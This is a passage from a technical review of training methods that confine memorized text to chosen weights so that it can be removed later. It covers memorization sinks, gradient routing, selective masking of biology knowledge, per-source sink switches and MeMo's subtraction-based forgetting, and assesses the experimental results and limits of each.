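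The more important limitation is that both studies created the storage sites they looked for. Ordinary training has no masks, so all the weights can learn from a passage, and the passage may end up spread over weights that are also used for other text. The oracle's results are evidence that knowing the site can help when there is one, but not that an ordinary model has one. The researchers partly concede this, writing that locating knowledge may not always be realistic and that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. For sensitive data, they suggest that developers may do better to train with gradient masking to confine memorization to chosen weights from the start.

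## Models trained to keep memorized text separate

A developer who decides before training which weights will hold memorized text doesn't have to search for those weights afterwards. This is worth doing only if memorized text is hard to remove after ordinary training, so Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tested how hard it is in *Memorization Sinks*.

### Odd strings and natural stories

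The researchers trained a 24-layer model with 344 million parameters on about 16 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one version of the data, 100 ordinary stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, they attached a string of random tokens to each of 100 stories before repeating them. Both versions also included 20,000 stories that appeared only once. The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated text, using two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had tested on planted sentences, and switched those neurons off.

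Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively, but the natural stories much less so. Hard Concrete had only partial success with either. With both methods, removing natural stories harmed the model's predictions for new stories more than removing random strings did. The model had also learned to predict the repeated stories and new ones at the same time, unlike most networks that memorize wrong labels.

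Much of the encouraging evidence on localization comes from unusual material such as wrong labels and altered number sequences, and this experiment is a reason not to extend it to ordinary prose. However, the comparison between random strings and stories isn't quite even, because a model can still guess much of a story's wording after forgetting it but can hardly predict a forgotten random string. The same degree of forgetting therefore raises the loss far more for a random string. That may explain why the strings seemed easier to remove, but it doesn't explain the greater damage to new stories.

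Ghosal and colleagues also argue mathematically that training favours shared storage. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose memorizing a token requires an extra score of 3. Raising one dedicated weight by 3 adds 9 to that sum, while raising three weights by 1 each adds only 3. If two of those three weights are also used for ordinary text, the solution with the smaller sum is the entangled one. The proof depends on there being a shared solution with a small sum that still fits all the other text, and there may not be one when the other text already fixes those weights.

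The paper calls entanglement inherent to current training methods. An experiment with two localization methods on one small model is too narrow to support that claim, especially since Huang and colleagues' pairs of models show that a harmless change can exist even if nobody knows how to find it.

### Why strict separation fails

Ghosal and colleagues tried the obvious approach of giving repeated text its own neurons. They divided the feed-forward neurons in each layer into two groups, and let repeated stories update only the first group and all other stories only the second. The model learned slowly and, even with all its neurons active, predicted new stories much worse than an ordinary model. This was partly because the second group never learned any general English from the repeated stories.

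Switching off the first group made the predictions even worse, and the effect grew as training went on. The researchers call the cause co-adaptation. Suppose the correct score for some common word is 3, and a memory neuron adds 1 to that score whatever the text. The other neurons then learn to add only 2. Removing the memory neuron leaves a score of 2, where a model trained without it would give 3, even though ordinary text never changed that neuron during training.

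### Neurons that depend on the text

Memorization sinks are designed to avoid both problems. They resemble the image-specific neurons of Maini and colleagues' example-tied dropout, but there are far fewer of them than there are training texts, so different texts have to share them. The procedure is as follows:

1. In each feed-forward layer, the developer makes some neurons shared and puts the rest in a pool of sinks. In the 344-million-parameter model, 70% were shared and 30% were sinks, or about 2,870 and 1,230 neurons per layer.
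2. Every training text gets an identifier, which stays the same each time the text recurs.
3. The identifier determines a random selection of 30% of the pool, about 370 sinks per layer. Only these are active for that text, along with all the shared neurons.
4. Training then proceeds as usual, and each text can update both the shared neurons and its own sinks.
5. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

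Nothing in this procedure tells the model to put memorized text in the sinks. It collects there because other texts interfere with them less. Between two appearances of a story, every other text updates the shared neurons and partly overwrites what they have learned about that story. A given sink is active for only 30% of other texts. In simplified form, what a neuron retains of a text is

$$M\approx a\,k-b\,q\,(N-k),$$

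where $k$ is the number of times the text appears in $N$ training steps, $a$ is what each appearance adds, $b$ is what each interfering text removes, and $q$ is the share of other texts for which the neuron is active. Take $k=100$, $N-k=10{,}000$, $a=1$ and $b=0.008$. A shared neuron, with $q=1$, retains 20. A sink with $q=0.3$ retains 76. With $q=0.7$ it would retain only 44, which fits the finding that the method broke down when 70% of the sinks were active for each text.

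Once the sinks can predict a story, its loss is low, so training does little to make the shared neurons learn it too. Sinks also prevent co-adaptation because each one is usually off, so the shared neurons don't learn to depend on its output.

The formal version of this argument assumes that the memorized next token never follows any other text. This is false for natural prose, where other texts constantly reinforce words like "the". But the researchers observed the predicted behaviour when they repeated a single story every 40 steps. In an ordinary model, the loss on that story kept rising and falling as the model forgot and relearned it. In a model with sinks, the loss varied less and stayed lower.

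### How much the sinks remove

With the pool switched off, the 344-million-parameter model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories, so it had kept the general benefit of the repetition. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them, so the shared neurons evidently still hold some information about those stories. If the loss of the model that hadn't memorized them were 1.5, for example, the sink model's would be 1.0, meaning a typical token probability of 0.37 instead of 0.22.

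Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text, with 5,000 repeated children's stories mixed in. After ordinary training, loss was about 200 times as high on new stories as on the repeated ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models still predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

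That is a large reduction in memorization without an obvious downside, but up to half of the gap remained. The researchers measured only loss and left extraction attacks for future work, so it is unclear how many stories a user could still extract word for word. They also didn't test whether retraining would bring the stories back.

The identifiers are a practical weakness. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier but did much worse at 50%. In the larger models, the identifier was a hash, a number computed from a document's exact tokens. A copy with one different comma would normally get a different hash and so activate different sinks. Near-duplicates account for much of the text that Pythia seems to have memorized after one exposure, and all copies of such text would have only the shared neurons in common.

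Switching off the whole pool also removes whatever the model learned from individual texts, which may include rare facts that users want. Children's stories contain few such facts, so these experiments would hardly reveal a loss like the one Maini and colleagues found on unusual images.

### Gradient routing

Developers may instead want to remove one subject and keep everything else. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing for each piece of training data which parts of the network it may change. If $a$ is the activation of a neuron, the method replaces it during training with

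$$a'=m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but counts as a constant when the computer calculates gradients. The output is therefore unchanged whatever the mask value $m$ is. With $m=1$, the gradient passes through the neuron as usual, and with $m=0$ it stops there.

In their main language experiment, the researchers wanted to make a 28-million-parameter model bad at stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. These stories made up 20% of the data. The researchers added extra neurons to some layers and, for selected tokens in these stories, lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

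When the researchers labelled all the forest stories, filtering them out of the training data was the method most robust to later retraining on 64 of them. But when they labelled only some, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Filtering leaves unlabelled stories in the training data, so the model still trains on them.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption. The labelled stories first create useful features in the extra neurons. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories and already predict part of the text, so the rest of the network has less to learn. An experiment with a 303-million-parameter model is consistent with this explanation. The researchers routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" also became associated with it.

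Performance on the other stories fell in proportion to the amount of data the researchers routed. The damage was even clearer in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, in which they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on general web text, which they wanted to preserve, than on biology texts (1.94 versus 1.69). They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it on two biology examples. The loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text, or about 20% and 3% higher in perplexity.

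The strict scheme that failed for repeated stories was based on gradient routing, but it barred ordinary stories from the memory neurons, whereas Cloud and colleagues let ordinary text update the whole network. The failure therefore does not directly test their method, although the harm to general text suggests that co-adaptation affects their method too.

### Routing with uncertain labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and measured its cost more carefully. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the subject to be removed, and divide the training data into three parts:

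- Text that clearly belongs to the subject passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that clearly doesn't belong passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Uncertain text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

The first rule blocks the gradients of the weights instead of the activations, which disturbs the rest of training less and closes routes by which information could reach the other weights. LACUNA used the same kind of mask to plant personal data. The second rule addresses co-adaptation in much the same way as the sinks do. After training, the reserved weights are permanently set to zero.

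To measure how much of the text ends up in the other weights, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, about 0.7%, leakage. With filtering, it is 100% by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models across the range tested, 8 to 64 million parameters.

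Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English. Biology is a harder test, since articles on medicine and chemistry are full of it. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons per layer for biology. They compared it with two filters, one that left out biology articles and a stricter one that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. To make the losses comparable, they calculated how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. These are the results in percent, where a negative number means the model did better than an ordinary one:

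| | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Selective masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Filter: biology | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Filter: biology and related subjects | 96 | 67 | −15 |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. Its penalty on general knowledge was 5% (6% elsewhere in the paper), whereas the filters did better than an ordinary model because they replaced the missing articles with other text. Masking's penalty on related subjects was substantial, at 38%.

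The removal was durable. When the researchers retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text, it needed 350 steps to recover its knowledge of biology, the same number as the model trained with the strict filter. An ordinary model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 50. We would expect this if the developers had deleted the weights that held the subject.

Shilov and colleagues also suggest that one training run could yield two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. With full masking, however, the complete model learned biology as poorly as if it had lost 85% of its computing. Relaxing some of the masks improved its learning of biology considerably.

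These results are only indirectly useful for memorized passages, because routing removes all the text on a subject at once, and the developers chose that subject before training. The researchers also tested a variant that they describe as close to memorization sinks, and it gave a worse trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. But this variant used the same neurons for all biology text, whereas memorization sinks work because they select neurons separately for each text.

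### A switch for every source

Deleting a single article requires finer control. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapted the sinks by tying each selection of sinks to a source, such as an article or a book. In this version, the sinks stay in the finished model, which activates those tied to the source that best matches the prompt. To unlearn a source, the developer stops the model from activating that source's sinks, without changing any weights. The model then uses the sinks of the next-closest source.

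A model with 1 billion parameters was trained on Wikipedia, with each of about 6 million articles treated as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared feed-forward neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which 100 were active for any one article. Two articles therefore have on average $100\times100/8{,}000=1.25$ sinks in common per layer.

The researchers tested the model's knowledge with fill-in-the-blank questions, comparing the probability of the correct answer with the average for plausible wrong ones. They also trained a second model without the target articles to show which facts should be removed. Switching off an article's sinks removed facts that appeared only in that article and that the second model couldn't supply. Facts that also appeared elsewhere, or that the second model could infer, remained. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization damaged facts from related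 articles about as fast as they removed those from the target article.

This is the closest that any experiment on selective removal came to matching retraining, and the loss of general ability was negligible. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, against 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Giving each article more sinks let the model learn more from it without making the article harder to remove.

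A second experiment used 5,000 clusters of web pages as sources, plus the seven Harry Potter novels as a single source. With the novels' sinks turned off, the model had a similar loss on the books to a model that had never trained on them, and it was similarly resistant to prompts optimized to extract their text. When the researchers trained both models on part of the books, the two models learned the rest at the same rate. An ordinary model that had unlearned the novels lost the benefit of unlearning within 10 steps of such training.

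The experiment is weaker evidence about verbatim memorization than it seems. Even with the sinks on, the model didn't recite the first sentence of the series. It continued "were proud" with "members of Hogwarts" and then produced a jumble of names from the books. The sinks evidently stored knowledge of the characters and setting more than a copy of that sentence.

### Switching off and deleting

The experiments switched the sinks off without destroying what they contain, so this is suppression by Deeb and Roger's standard, however closely the outputs match a retrained model's. The retraining test started with the novels' sinks switched off, so it shows only that the rest of the model doesn't contain the books. Someone with a copy of the weights could turn the sinks on again if they knew the source's identifier and how the model chooses which sinks to use.

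This suppression is still much better than the kind that ordinary unlearning produces, because the developer knows where the information is and can set the relevant weights to zero, an option Ghosal and colleagues mention. In the Wikipedia model, though, deleting one article's sinks would also remove sinks that other articles use. With 6 million articles and 100 of 8,000 sinks for each, every sink serves about 75,000 articles. Each deletion removes a random 1.25% of the pool, so every other article loses only about 1% of its sinks, but half the pool would be gone after about 55 deletions ($0.9875^{55}\approx0.5$). A company that runs the model on its own servers could switch off any number of sources, but one that publishes the weights would have to choose between real deletion and keeping the rest of the model's knowledge.

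### Deletion by subtraction

If a memory had a completely specified storage mechanism, a developer could remove one entry without touching the others, even when they share the same weights. Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2025), in *MeMo*, describe a language model of this kind. It doesn't learn by gradient descent. It represents every token by a random vector, combines the vectors of several tokens into a key $s$, and stores the next token's vector $y$ by adding their product to a matrix:

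$$C=\sum_{(s,y)} s\,y^{\top}$$

To find the next token, the model multiplies the key $s$ by the matrix $C$. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so $s^{\top}C$ is close to the $y$ stored with that key. In the paper's example, the model has stored "in the mathematics and" with "physics" as the next word. Given "in the mathematics or", it still produces "physics", but with a weight of 0.75, because three of the four words match.

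Forgetting means subtracting the same product:

$$C\leftarrow C-s\,y^{\top}$$

Subtracting the pair leaves exactly the matrix that the model would have had if it had never stored it. Every entry of the matrix also holds contributions from other sequences, but these are added together, so subtracting one leaves the others unchanged. If the pair occurred in two documents, subtracting it once leaves the other copy in place, as retraining without one of the documents would. A single-layer MeMo therefore meets the standard for exact unlearning with one subtraction, provided the developer knows the text and is sure that the model stored it, since subtracting a text that was never stored would leave its negative in the matrix.

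In the version with several layers, the lower layers store codes for groups of tokens, and the last layer uses these codes to find the next token. The forgetting rule changes only the last layer, so the lower ones may still reveal which sequences the model once stored. Subtracting the codes too could damage the model's memory of other texts, because it stores each code only once even if several texts share it.

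Zanzotto and colleagues define forgetting but don't test it. Their experiments measure how many random sequences MeMo can store, and this number grows in proportion to its parameters. They don't compare its language ability with that of an ordinary transformer, so MeMo is best seen as a demonstration of principle. It does show that precise removal doesn't require separate weights. Removal depends instead on knowing what each text contributed to the weights, and in a transformer that contribution depends on everything the model had learned before.

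### Does choosing the site replace understanding it?

None of these methods can repair an existing model. A developer training a new one could simply leave out the unwanted text. Building in separation is useful when the labels are incomplete, when repeated text helps general learning, or when nobody knows yet which sources will have to be removed.

Even then, the developer has to choose the units of removal in advance. If each article has its own selection of sinks, the developer can remove an article, but a person who asks to be forgotten may appear in forty articles alongside other people. A quotation shared by several sources will remain if any one of them is removed, and the copyright holder may object. It is also unknown whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and nobody has tested these methods on a model with more than 1.7 billion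 parameters.

Cloud and colleagues argue that developers don't need to fully understand a network if they can control where it learns a few critical things. The results partly support this. Shilov and colleagues durably removed biology knowledge without knowing where an ordinary model stores it, and the article-level switches didn't require knowing this either.

These designs rely on findings about ordinary models. Ghosal and colleagues put their sinks in the feed-forward layers because earlier research had located memorized material there, and they activated them rarely because other studies had shown how interference makes networks forget. The strict scheme controlled exactly which weights each text could change, but it didn't use the finding about interference, and it failed. A developer needs to know what kinds of weights can hold memorized text, though not which neurons would have held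 a particular paragraph.

The sinks leave the attention weights shared by all texts, and it is still unclear how much memorized text those weights store. Huang and colleagues could not get a small model to memorize passages by training attention alone, which suggests that sharing these weights is fairly safe. But most of the weights that Eichin and colleagues zeroed to stop recitation were in attention layers. If larger models store part of a passage there, switching off its sinks will leave that part behind. This may be one reason why up to half of the gap remained in the larger models with sinks.
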